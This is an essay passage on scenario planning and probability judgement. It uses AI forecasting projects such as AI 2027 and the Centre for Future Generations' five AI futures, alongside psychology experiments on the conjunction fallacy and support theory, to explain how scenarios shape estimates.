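A low joint probability is a stronger objection to a plan. If a normative scenario reaches its goal only when ten governments and companies all do their part, and each has a 0.8 chance of doing so given that the earlier ones have, the plan has an 11% chance of working. It then needs fewer steps or an explanation of what happens when one fails.

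### The most likely path and a typical one

Choosing the most likely event at each point does not make a scenario realistic, as Lifland explained. If there is a 3% chance each month that something drastic happens, such as a war or a sudden technical breakthrough, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome for each month will produce a history in which nothing drastic ever happens.

If each month's chance is the same whatever happened before, the probability of getting through 24 months without a drastic event is 0.97 to the 24th power, or about 48%. This quiet path is by far the most likely single path. A path with one drastic event in, say, the seventh month and none in the others has a probability of only 1.5%. But there are 24 paths with exactly one event and many more with two or more, and together they make up the other 52%. Over five years, the quiet path is still the most likely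 one, at 16%, but the probability of at least one drastic event is 84%.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a die that can illustrate the same point without any politics. The die has four green faces and two red ones. If someone rolls it twenty times, the most likely sequence is all green, because green is more likely than red on every roll. Yet that sequence has a probability of only about 1 in 3,300, and a typical series has 13 or 14 greens. A realistic example of twenty rolls would therefore include some reds, even though any particular sequence with reds is less likely than all green.

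A representative scenario therefore needs roughly as many surprises as the probabilities imply, which at 3% a month is one or two in five years. The author can't know which surprises will happen or when, so the chosen ones will almost certainly be wrong in detail. Lifland said that his team tried to avoid making the story too normal but probably should have included more drastic events. He also acknowledged that critics can call any such event far-fetched. By his account, the team never worked out exactly what it was trying to maximise, so readers can't tell how much of the calm in *AI 2027* is a prediction.

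### The most likely year

The year a forecaster considers most likely can be earlier than the forecaster's median year. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the cumulative probability is 46% at the end of 2029 and 55% at the end of 2030. These figures are invented, but forecasts for new technologies often have this shape, because an invention cannot arrive before today and can be delayed for decades.

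In the example, the forecaster thinks there is an 84% chance that 2027 is the wrong year, although no other year is a better guess. A reader who sees "2027" in a title can easily miss this.

Lifland told AXRP that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication that median had moved later, and 2027 was roughly the team's mode. The team kept the date partly because moving the breakthrough to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story, whereas adjusting the figures for computing power hardly affected it. A long scenario takes more work to revise than a probability does, so it may lag behind its writers' opinions.

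The two endings raise a similar difficulty, because readers who see them given similar standing may assume they are equally likely. Lifland said the team added the second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem more confident than they were. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, understood the writers to consider the race ending more likely, and Lifland did not dispute this. He agreed that humanity is luckier in the slowdown ending than it should expect to be. The team had tried to write a good outcome that needed less luck but could not make one seem realistic.

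### Three ways to build a set

A scenario set is several scenarios built together to span the main uncertainties. The simplest way to build one is with a two-by-two matrix. The planners list the uncertainties that matter for their decision and choose the two that seem most important and hardest to predict. They pick two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty and write a story for each of the four combinations. The benefits agency could cross "few claimants have agents" and "most claimants have agents" with "officials must decide every claim" and "programs may decide". The method takes little more than a workshop, and a minister can remember four stories.

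The disadvantages are that the matrix has no systematic place for anything outside the two chosen uncertainties, and that its boxes look equally important. Suppose each uncertainty in the agency's matrix has two equally likely outcomes, but parliament is much more willing to let programs decide once most claimants have agents. Two of the boxes might then have a probability of 40% each and the other two 10% each, although all four stories would still be the same length.

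Morphological analysis handles more factors. The planners first list the factors and the states each could take. Six factors with three states each give 3⁶ = 729 possible futures, which are too many to consider one by one, so the planners look at pairs of states and rule out those that can't occur together. Six factors make 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of states, so this takes 135 judgements. Each pair of states they reject removes up to 81 futures. They then group similar remaining futures and write a story for each group.

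If the planners finish with five scenarios, they have described five of the 729 combinations, or 0.7%. Those five could account for most of the probability or almost none, because the combinations aren't equally likely and some are impossible. The 0.7% therefore doesn't measure how much of what could happen the set covers, or imply a 99.3% chance of something else. It also depends on how the planners set up the exercise. If they add a seventh factor with three states, the total rises to 2,187 and the share falls to 0.2%, though nothing in the world has changed. A scenario also usually stands for a group of similar futures, which a count of single combinations ignores.

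In cross-impact analysis, planners do estimate probabilities. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the method to Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, two of Herman Kahn's colleagues at RAND, and describes the version developed at the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation. It has these steps:

1. Experts choose up to 24 descriptors, meaning trends or issues that bear on the question.
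2. They give each descriptor two to four possible states in a target year, and a starting probability for each state.
3. They fill in a matrix that sets every state against the states of all the other descriptors, judging how much one would raise or lower the chance of the other.
4. A computer program uses these judgements to push each probability up to 1 or down to 0, so that every descriptor ends in a definite state. The resulting states form a scenario.
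5. The program groups the scenarios by how frequently they come up, and the planners read these frequencies as revised probabilities.

In a small version of the benefits example, experts might start with a probability of 0.5 that most claimants have agents and 0.3 that claims triple. If most claimants have agents, the program might raise the probability of tripling to 0.55, and if they don't, lower it to 0.05. Both would then occur in about 27 runs out of 100, whereas multiplying the starting probabilities would give 15.

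This corrects the mistake of treating connected events as independent, but it requires many judgements. With 24 descriptors of three states each, the matrix has nearly 5,000 cells, which experts fill in from opinion. The resulting frequencies therefore come from a model of what the experts believe, not from observed outcomes.

### Nine factors and five AI futures

The five AI futures by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues show how a real project dealt with the combinations. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published them in July 2025 with an unusually full account of the method. The team began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It kept nine that seemed as independent of one another as possible and set aside others as causes (such as a global economic crisis) or effects (such as job losses) of the nine. It then treated each of the nine as either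 true or false.

| Factor | True if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know how to give AI their goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
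| Narrow American lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched very large projects to win the race |
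| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, restrict the most powerful models |

Nine factors with two states each give 512 combinations. The team published four rules for discarding some of them:

- It dropped futures with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, because misalignment is less of a danger when AI remains less capable.
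- It dropped futures with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, unless there was also a multilateral agreement.
- It dropped an escalating rivalry without automated research as unrealistic.
- It dropped one combination of open-weight models and guardrails, in order to concentrate on futures where people misuse such models.

Together, these rules leave 210 combinations, but they exclude futures for different reasons. The rule about rivalry removes futures the team judged unlikely. The rule about open-weight models reflects a choice of subject, and the team says it left those futures out "not because it is unlikely" that they will happen. (The explanation doesn't match the printed rule. The explanation excludes open models that nobody misuses, while the rule lists open models with failed guardrails. The count is 210 either way.) A future missing from the set may therefore be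 improbable or just less useful to policymakers, and a reader who sees only the five stories can't tell which.

The rule about the front-runner has an unstated assumption that makes it exclude a possible future along with the contradictory ones. If the front-runner is American, it must be at least a year ahead of its Chinese competitors, so the lead can't be narrow. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer would also be "less than a year ahead" of it, if we read the phrase literally, so the rule removes that future too. The rules also show that the nine factors are far from independent, since rivalry depends on automated research and the size of the lead depends on who is in front. Multiplying nine separate probabilities would therefore give the wrong answer for almost any combination.

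The team then grouped the remaining ones into about ten narratives and asked 20 outside experts for comments. In the "Arms Race" scenario, the team had assumed that a state-backed race would lead to acute conflict, but experts suggested that the two powers might settle into a long standoff, so the final version has both endings. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges the scenarios by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The team had started with nine factors but returned to something like a two-by-two matrix, presumably because readers can remember it.

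The more gradual scenarios include "Plateau", in which developers run out of good training data, AI agents keep making basic errors in long tasks, and investors lose interest. Even in this scenario, the team estimates that the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5 times a year, compared with 3.5 times in the fastest scenario, "Take off". The scenarios differ much more in what developers achieve with that computing power than in its initial growth rate.

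Ten endings are about 5% of 210 combinations, but as with the five out of 729, that share doesn't measure how likely they are. The set also isn't independent of other AI scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts, and the team took cues from Kokotajlo's story of 2026. If both projects describe AI speeding up its own development, their agreement partly reflects one group's view.

### When most of a set is about one danger

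Ninety percent of RAND's 1960 nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which makes them an extreme case of an unbalanced set. Kanwisher's *Cognitive Heuristics and American Security Policy* (1989) used such examples to argue that bad security arguments survive refutation because common mental shortcuts support them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999) quotes her complaint that extreme scenarios had distorted strategic priorities "at the expense of less flashy but more likely ones".

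Suppose that surprise attacks made up 5% of the probability of nuclear war, and that escalating crises, accidents and misunderstandings made up the rest. A planner who gave every scenario in the set equal weight would treat surprise attack as eighteen times likelier than it was. RAND's analysts might have replied that they chose scenarios by the size of the danger, since a surprise attack could destroy the forces meant to answer it. That is a reasonable way to choose, provided that nobody then uses the number of scenarios of each kind to estimate how likely that kind is.

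Preparing for one danger can also make another worse. According to Montgomery and Nelson, Kanwisher argued that fear of surprise attack led governments to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch and to design their decision-making for speed. Both measures made an accidental war more likely, and few scenarios in the set would have drawn attention to this risk.

RAND later produced a wide range of scenarios for the early 21st century in *How Nuclear War Might Start* (Digby, Millot and Schwabe, 1988), after a Pentagon office asked for more breadth in official war games. But all the scenarios in a varied set can still share a bias. Michaels, in *Politically unthinkable?*, argues that nuclear weapons are used so readily in scenarios, though nobody has used them in war since 1945, because scenario writers leave out the political difficulty of deciding to use them. If he is right, adding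 more scenarios of the same kind would not remove the bias.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Kahn and Pierre Wack kept probabilities out of their scenarios, and most scenario planners have followed them. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric attached probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market in 1971, but Wilson gave up the practice after moving to SRI. Millett collects the planners' reasons. Probabilities make scenarios look more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, and managers then focus on the "most likely" story, although an unlikely one may pose the greatest threat. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on its probability, so trying to assign one may undermine the shared understanding the exercise was meant to create.

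Treating all the scenarios as equally likely means assigning them probabilities, so the planners who conclude that managers should do this are mistaken on their own terms. If four scenarios cover every possibility, each gets 25%. If the team then splits one scenario into two, each gets 20%, although nobody has learned anything.

A better objection is that probabilities have to add up to 100% over a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can write that list for a distant future. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s partly for this reason. A forecaster can add an entry for "something else", but has little basis for deciding how probable to make it. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, takes an alternative from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who graded an outcome by how surprised a person would be if it happened.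 Several rival outcomes can all be unsurprising, and thinking of another doesn't make the others more surprising. This fits the way planners talk about plausibility. But because the grades don't add up to a fixed total, a minister can't use them to calculate whether a precaution is worth the money.

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) takes a more practical approach and counts a scenario as sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence that it could occur. Critics can check that evidence, but a minister is still left with several scenarios that all meet the standard.

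One argument for giving scenarios probabilities is that some decisions depend on them. Some policies, like the benefits agency's two-year contract, are useful in every scenario. But *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a strategy will more often work in some scenarios and fail in others, and then planners have to decide which are more likely. Suppose that a ten-year contract would save the agency 3 million euros if claims stay level and cost it 9 million if they triple. The contract is worth signing only if the chance of tripling is below 25%. The officials don't have to agree on a precise number, since one who thinks the chance is 5% and another who thinks it is 15% would both sign.

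Millett, who ran at least 100 scenario projects, mostly with Battelle's software, adds that people who refuse to state probabilities still form preferences among scenarios. Executives favour the ones that suit their company's culture or their hopes. Writing down a number forces them to explain it, and colleagues can then challenge the explanation. Millett has a stake in the method, but this argument doesn't depend on his experience. His advice on when to use probabilities is weaker. He recommends them where there is enough time and money and where the company's culture is comfortable with numbers. That comfort may predict whether managers will accept an estimate, but it has no bearing on whether the estimate is good.

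The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its five scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it. Yet it also tells readers that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The five scenarios cannot support that claim about probability, because the team had already decided which futures to write about. A rough probability with reasons would have been easier to criticise than the word "unlikely".

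Both attitudes can fail badly. Montgomery and Nelson describe how American agencies did not act on warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought the plot highly unlikely. The agencies in effect treated a small probability as zero and gave too little thought to what an attack would do. Later, under the "one percent doctrine", the American government treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, which Montgomery and Nelson connect with its excessive vigilance over Iraq's supposed weapons.

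Ramírez and Selin argue in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) that planners should stop treating plausibility and probability as alternatives and consider more ways of combining them, though they call their proposals tentative. One workable combination is to estimate the probability of the broader events on which a decision depends and leave the detailed story without a number, since its joint probability will be so small that comparing it with others isn't useful. The agency, for example, would estimate the chance that claims at least double by 2035, by any route, without assigning a probability to the story in which its claimants' agents bring back the queues. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, takes a similar approach, linking scenarios to separate forecasting questions and revising the scenarios when the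 answers are surprising.

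## What scenarios do to people's judgement

The officials who estimate whether claims will double may already have read a scenario in which claims double. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how such scenarios affect people's estimates, and have mostly found that describing how an event could happen makes it seem more likely. This improves people's judgement if they had underestimated how likely the event was, and makes it worse if they had not.

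### A diplomatic break, with and without an invasion

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered questions from Tversky and Kahneman about the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

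The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The second figure should not exceed the first. Psychologists call this violation of the conjunction rule the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters made the same error on a question about oil, and students in British Columbia made it on a question about a flood.

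| Who answered | The outcome alone | The outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The superpowers suspend relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland and the superpowers suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

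Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A forecaster who reads about the invasion thinks a break in relations would be quite likely to follow, and this higher figure raises the estimate that both will happen. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption will think of high prices anyway. If so, a scenario changes estimates most when it gives readers a convincing cause they would not have thought of themselves.

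Another of their experiments separates the effect of a causal link from that of detail. They told 115 students that a health survey had included a randomly chosen man, Mr F., and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% of the students chose it. The researchers then gave the age to a different man, Mr G., so that it no longer helped to explain the heart attack. The statement was just as detailed, but only 29% of a new group made the error. The causal links that allow critics to check a scenario therefore also make it more persuasive.

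Tversky and Kahneman also warn that stories favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps. The benefits agency can easily describe how its program will succeed: the supplier delivers on time, the officials learn to use it, and the queues shrink. Failure is harder to tell as a story because it can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, as with the cancellation of the school district's contract. If ten independent causes each had a 5% chance of making the program fail, its overall chance of failing would be about 40%.

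### Whether the forecasters were wrong

Some psychologists object that people in these experiments may not use "probable" in the mathematical sense. The objection is strongest for Tversky and Kahneman's most famous question, about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31 and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cares deeply about discrimination. Most people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. If they take "probable" to mean something like "believable", their answer is reasonable, because the feminist bank teller fits the description better.

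Tversky and Kahneman tested this by offering bets, which did not require anyone to interpret the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it turned up somewhere in twenty rolls of the die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence turns up whenever the longer one does, so it is the better bet. But 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, which has a higher proportion of greens and looks more typical of the die.

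Students could understand the rule when someone stated it. The researchers showed another 88 students an argument for each sequence, and 76% picked the correct argument. But few people notice without prompting that one event contains another, and readers of a scenario seldom have a shorter version to compare it with.

A stronger objection applies to the question about Poland. Forecasters who read only about a suspension of relations may not have thought of an invasion, and could reasonably have raised their estimate of a suspension from any cause if someone had mentioned one. On this view, the scenario gave useful information to the group that read it, and the other group made the mistake of underrating the chance of a suspension. The experiment cannot rule this out, because each person judged only one version. The two averages are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which was closer to the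 truth.

This objection doesn't apply to the bets or the heart attack question, because the same person saw both options and had nothing new to learn from the longer one. The conjunction fallacy is therefore a real error. But a reader who raises an estimate after reading an AI scenario may be making this error or may have noticed a danger they had overlooked.

### Imagining an election result

People can also come to think an event more likely just by imagining it, without reading a story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. The students who imagined a Carter victory thought him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although the exercise gave neither group new information about the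 campaign.

In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Imagining an event therefore doesn't change every related judgement. This may be because a single memorable event is easier to picture than a list of wins and losses, though the experiment did not test that.

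Carroll also asked some participants in both experiments to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. He concluded that events seem likelier when they are easier to imagine, even if people don't work out how those events would happen. This seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that a causal link matters. However, students who imagined Carter winning may have thought of reasons on their own, in which case asking them to explain would have added little.

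In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2023) model how people imagine risks they have little or no experience of. In their model, recalling some experiences makes others harder to recall, and people use the ones they recall to simulate the new event, even if those experiences concern something else. Their survey during the Covid pandemic found signs of this. People who overestimated the share of Americans with red hair also tended to be more pessimistic about Covid. Nobody has lived through transformative AI, so readers of a scenario about it probably also draw on memories of other things, including films. A written scenario may then have a large influence because readers have so few relevant memories to recall instead.

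### How a longer list raises a probability

In the experiments on the conjunction fallacy, people overrate an event after someone adds a condition to it. Merely listing the ways an event could occur has a similar effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that such effects occur because people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

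If s stands for the support that a person finds for a description, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

judged P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Tversky and Koehler call replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities "unpacking". Unpacking a description usually increases the support people find for it. Suppose an official finds 2 units of support for "claims at least double by 2035" and 8 for "they do not". Her judged probability of doubling is 2/10, or 20%. A colleague then rewrites the first description as "claims at least double because claimants have agents, because more people fall ill, because parliament relaxes the rules, or for any other reason". The event is the same, but the support might rise to 3.5, which makes her judged probability 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If the colleague also lists reasons why claims might not double, and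 the support for that side rises to 12, her judged probability falls to 3.5/15.5, or about 23%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses. On the short list, "none of the above" averaged 50%. On the long list, the same possibilities received a total of 69%, and gastroenteritis received 16% instead of 31%.

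The longer list may well have produced the better diagnosis, because it reminded doctors of diseases they could have missed. That explanation is less plausible for a second experiment. In it, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each judged how likely one of four possible outcomes was for a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital after a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
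| He survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The patient can have only one of these outcomes, so the total should be 100%. Every group also gave its outcome a higher probability than the frequencies in the medical literature supported. Here, focusing on one possibility made the estimates less accurate.

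When there were only two possibilities, the excess disappeared. Of 149 medical students in Toronto, half judged the probability that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The excess therefore arises when the alternative to the named outcome is a vague collection of other things, not whenever people are asked about an outcome. A scenario creates this situation whenever it describes one future in detail and leaves all the others as "something else".

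Descriptions can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and added that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did, although her symptoms were the same.

### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

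The political psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the effect of a full scenario exercise for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts on politics to imagine how Canada might break up and how the Japanese economy might develop. According to Econlib's (2006) summary of the book, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

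The experts first considered the abstract possibility that Canada would break up, then specific ways it could happen. Quebec might secede, for example, after which the Maritime provinces might hold on to Ontario while Alberta considered joining the United States. Each story made sense, so the experts gave it a substantial probability. They did not lower the probabilities of the others to match, because, as Tetlock puts it, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

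A total of 158% proves that the experts were inconsistent, but not that their forecasts became worse. They could have raised their estimates more for the outcomes that occurred than for those that did not. But when Tetlock compared the probabilities with what happened, he found that the exercise had led the experts to raise their estimates for events that did not occur.

The experts most affected were open-minded specialists in the country concerned. Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but hedgehogs were less affected by the scenario exercise because they tended to dismiss stories that did not suit their theories. A hedgehog convinced that economic interests hold Canada together can reject the story about Alberta at once, while a fox will admit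 that it could happen. A fox who specialises in Canada also knows enough about oil revenues and provincial politics to fill in the missing steps.

The same openness helps foxes when they face real evidence. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an event changed their opinions by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. If an expert should have gone from 80% to 30% after a surprise, a typical fox would have gone to about 50% and a typical hedgehog to about 70%. But foxes also seem to have revised their opinions in response to stories they had just made up, which are not evidence in the way that an election result is.

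*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found a similar pattern in experts' views of the past. Experts who had strong theories and liked firm explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken a different course. But the experiments also suggested that experts' theories did not entirely determine their reasoning. Experts who worked through particular what-if stories could surprise themselves, and the more effort they put into exploring alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

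Hedgehogs avoided this error because they resist new ideas in general, which made them worse forecasters elsewhere. Their result therefore doesn't mean that dogmatic people should judge scenarios. It would make more sense to let foxes develop the stories and then have someone check their probabilities.

### How the same exercise can help

Scenario planners have long claimed that their method cures overconfidence. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain some future number, such as next year's oil price, the ranges are usually too narrow and miss more than one time in ten. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reports that people widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Wider ranges are an improvement only when the original ones would have missed too often, since anyone could avoid missing by saying that the oil price will be between $1 and $1,000.

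Confidence and the width of a range can also change separately, and Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek distinguished the two in their 1996 study of how scenarios affect forecasts. After studying several scenarios, an official might give a wider range for the number of claims yet feel surer that she has understood the problem. Someone who asked only how confident she felt would miss the improvement in her range.

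In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. This is evidence that scenarios can make people think more consistently about a choice, but it doesn't show whether people become better at estimating how likely a future is.

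Forecasting tournaments test accuracy by comparing thousands of forecasts with events. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested training against bias in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The training took less than an hour and made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate than those who had none. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, some forecasters in the project learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios. The scenario lessons taught them to question assumptions, identify the forces behind events, consider the best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Scenario thinking was therefore part of a programme that improved forecasts, but the overall improvement can't be credited to scenarios alone.

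These results are compatible with Tetlock's. Scenarios tend to raise the probability that people give to unusual outcomes, and whether that helps depends on where they started. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the average score over many such events is

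p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better. Nobody can avoid the first term, which comes from chance, but the second grows as the forecast gets further from the truth.

Suppose that claims have a 30% chance of rising by half before 2035, and that an official puts the chance at 10%. After a scenario exercise, she raises her estimate to 25%. The avoidable part of her error, which is the squared gap between her estimate and the true probability, falls from 0.04 to 0.0025. Suppose also that parliament has a 1% chance of abolishing the agency, and that the exercise raises her estimate of this from 1% to 16%. Her avoidable error on this question rises from zero to 0.0225. The exercise raised both estimates by 15 points, but only the first became more accurate.

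Scenario exercises can improve a forecast by widening a range that is too narrow, which moves probability towards outcomes the forecaster had wrongly neglected. They can also distort a forecast by making a remote event so vivid that it seems more likely than it is. The same exercise can do both, so an average over many questions may hide a benefit on some and harm on others.

People start with very different estimates about transformative AI. A scenario in which superintelligence arrives by 2030 might help a reader who had never considered the possibility and mislead one who already overestimated its likelihood. Measuring only the average change in readers' estimates would not show whether the scenario had improved their judgement, especially since nobody yet knows the right answer.

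### Whether the usual remedies work

Planners often recommend reading several scenarios instead of one. Tetlock's experts considered several, and the total of their probabilities rose to 158%, so adding more stories is not enough. The content of the stories matters more. When the Stanford doctors saw more diagnoses listed by name, the probability they gave to gastroenteritis fell by almost half. Redelmeier and colleagues advise physicians to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A scenario set that followed this advice would describe a future in which claims stay level as fully as one in which they triple, with named people and causes, even if the level future were less interesting to read about.

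Another remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose an official begins with an 80% chance that claims stay roughly level, 15% that they double and 5% that they triple. After the exercise, she gives 70%, 48% and 40%, which add up to 158%. If she divides each figure by 1.58, she gets about 44%, 30% and 25%. The total is now right apart from rounding, but the chance of tripling is still five times her first estimate, and she hasn't found out whether the exercise gave her a reason for such a large change.

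The Stanford experiment also shows the limits of this remedy. Redelmeier and colleagues told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%. The doctors with the short list still gave gastroenteritis nearly twice the probability that the others did. A fixed total keeps people from giving too much probability to everything, but the choice of categories still influences how they divide that total.

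Readers can also write down their estimates before they read a scenario. Tetlock's experts had in effect done this, since they gave consistent probabilities before the exercise, and they were still inconsistent afterwards. But a reader who has her earlier estimate can see how far she has moved and ask why. If she learned from the scenario that AI agents can file appeals, she has a reason to raise her estimate. If she already knew everything in it and has merely pictured the queues, she should probably return to her first estimate.

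Tversky and Kahneman found that changing the question reduced errors more than any of their attempts to correct people in the Linda problem. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. In the original version, 65% of the students gave a higher percentage for the second group.

| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
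|---|---|
| Percentages of all the men | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, and also how many were over 55 | 11% |

The benefits agency could use the same format by asking its officials to imagine 100 agencies that buy the program, and to estimate the number where most claimants will have agents, the number where claims will double, and the number where both will happen. This is fairly natural for something many agencies do. It may work less well for transformative AI, because 100 imaginary futures of the world are harder to picture than 100 men in a survey, and the experiment did not test whether people can reason about them as clearly.

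### From short questions to long scenarios

Many participants in these experiments were students, but expertise gave only limited protection. On the heart attack question with percentages, 28% of advanced Stanford students who had taken statistics courses made the error, compared with 65% of students without that training. But the professional forecasters in Istanbul and the doctors at Stanford and in Tel Aviv were answering questions about their own work, and how the questions described the possibilities still influenced them. It would probably influence a minister's advisers too.

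The size of the effect is harder to apply to long AI scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, so their percentages do not indicate how often people make such errors in daily life. Their description of an invasion of Poland was also only half a sentence long, whereas *AI 2027* describes several years of events and has footnotes. A longer story has more causal links, which could make it more convincing, but it also gives sceptical readers more to reject. Readers of a long scenario can argue about it with colleagues for weeks, while most participants in these studies answered at once. Tetlock's exercise is the closest to real scenario work because his experts developed detailed stories in their own field.

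None of these experiments measured beliefs about AI before and after people read a scenario. The nearest work is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Tetlock, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and others (listed in Tetlock 2025). It examined how far adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their disagreement, could change beliefs about the risks of AI. Participants in a debate face an opponent's objections, unlike readers of a published story, so the effect of debate on beliefs is a poor guide to how *AI 2027* affects its readers.

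A direct test would assign people at random to read *AI 2027*, an essay of the same length that makes the same argument without a story, or something unrelated. Researchers would ask them how probable various outcomes are before they read, just after, and some months later, including outcomes the scenario leaves out, such as a long plateau. Comparing readers of the story with readers of the essay would separate the effect of the story from that of its arguments. If readers of the story raised their probability of superintelligence by 2030 without lowering the probability of anything else, they would have repeated the error Tetlock found in his experts on Canada.

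## How scenario exercises help people learn and anticipate perspectives

People can learn from a scenario even if it doesn't improve their forecasts. They may discover a question they had not considered, or see how a decision looks to someone affected by it. Planners usually pursue these aims with a scenario exercise, an organised activity in which people write, play through or discuss scenarios.

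What people learn depends on their part in the exercise. A writer has to fill the gaps in a story and sometimes finds nothing that fits. A player has to act on interests that are not her own. The organisation that pays for the exercise benefits only if it changes a later decision, and there is much less evidence that this happens than that players enjoy the exercise.

### What writers find out

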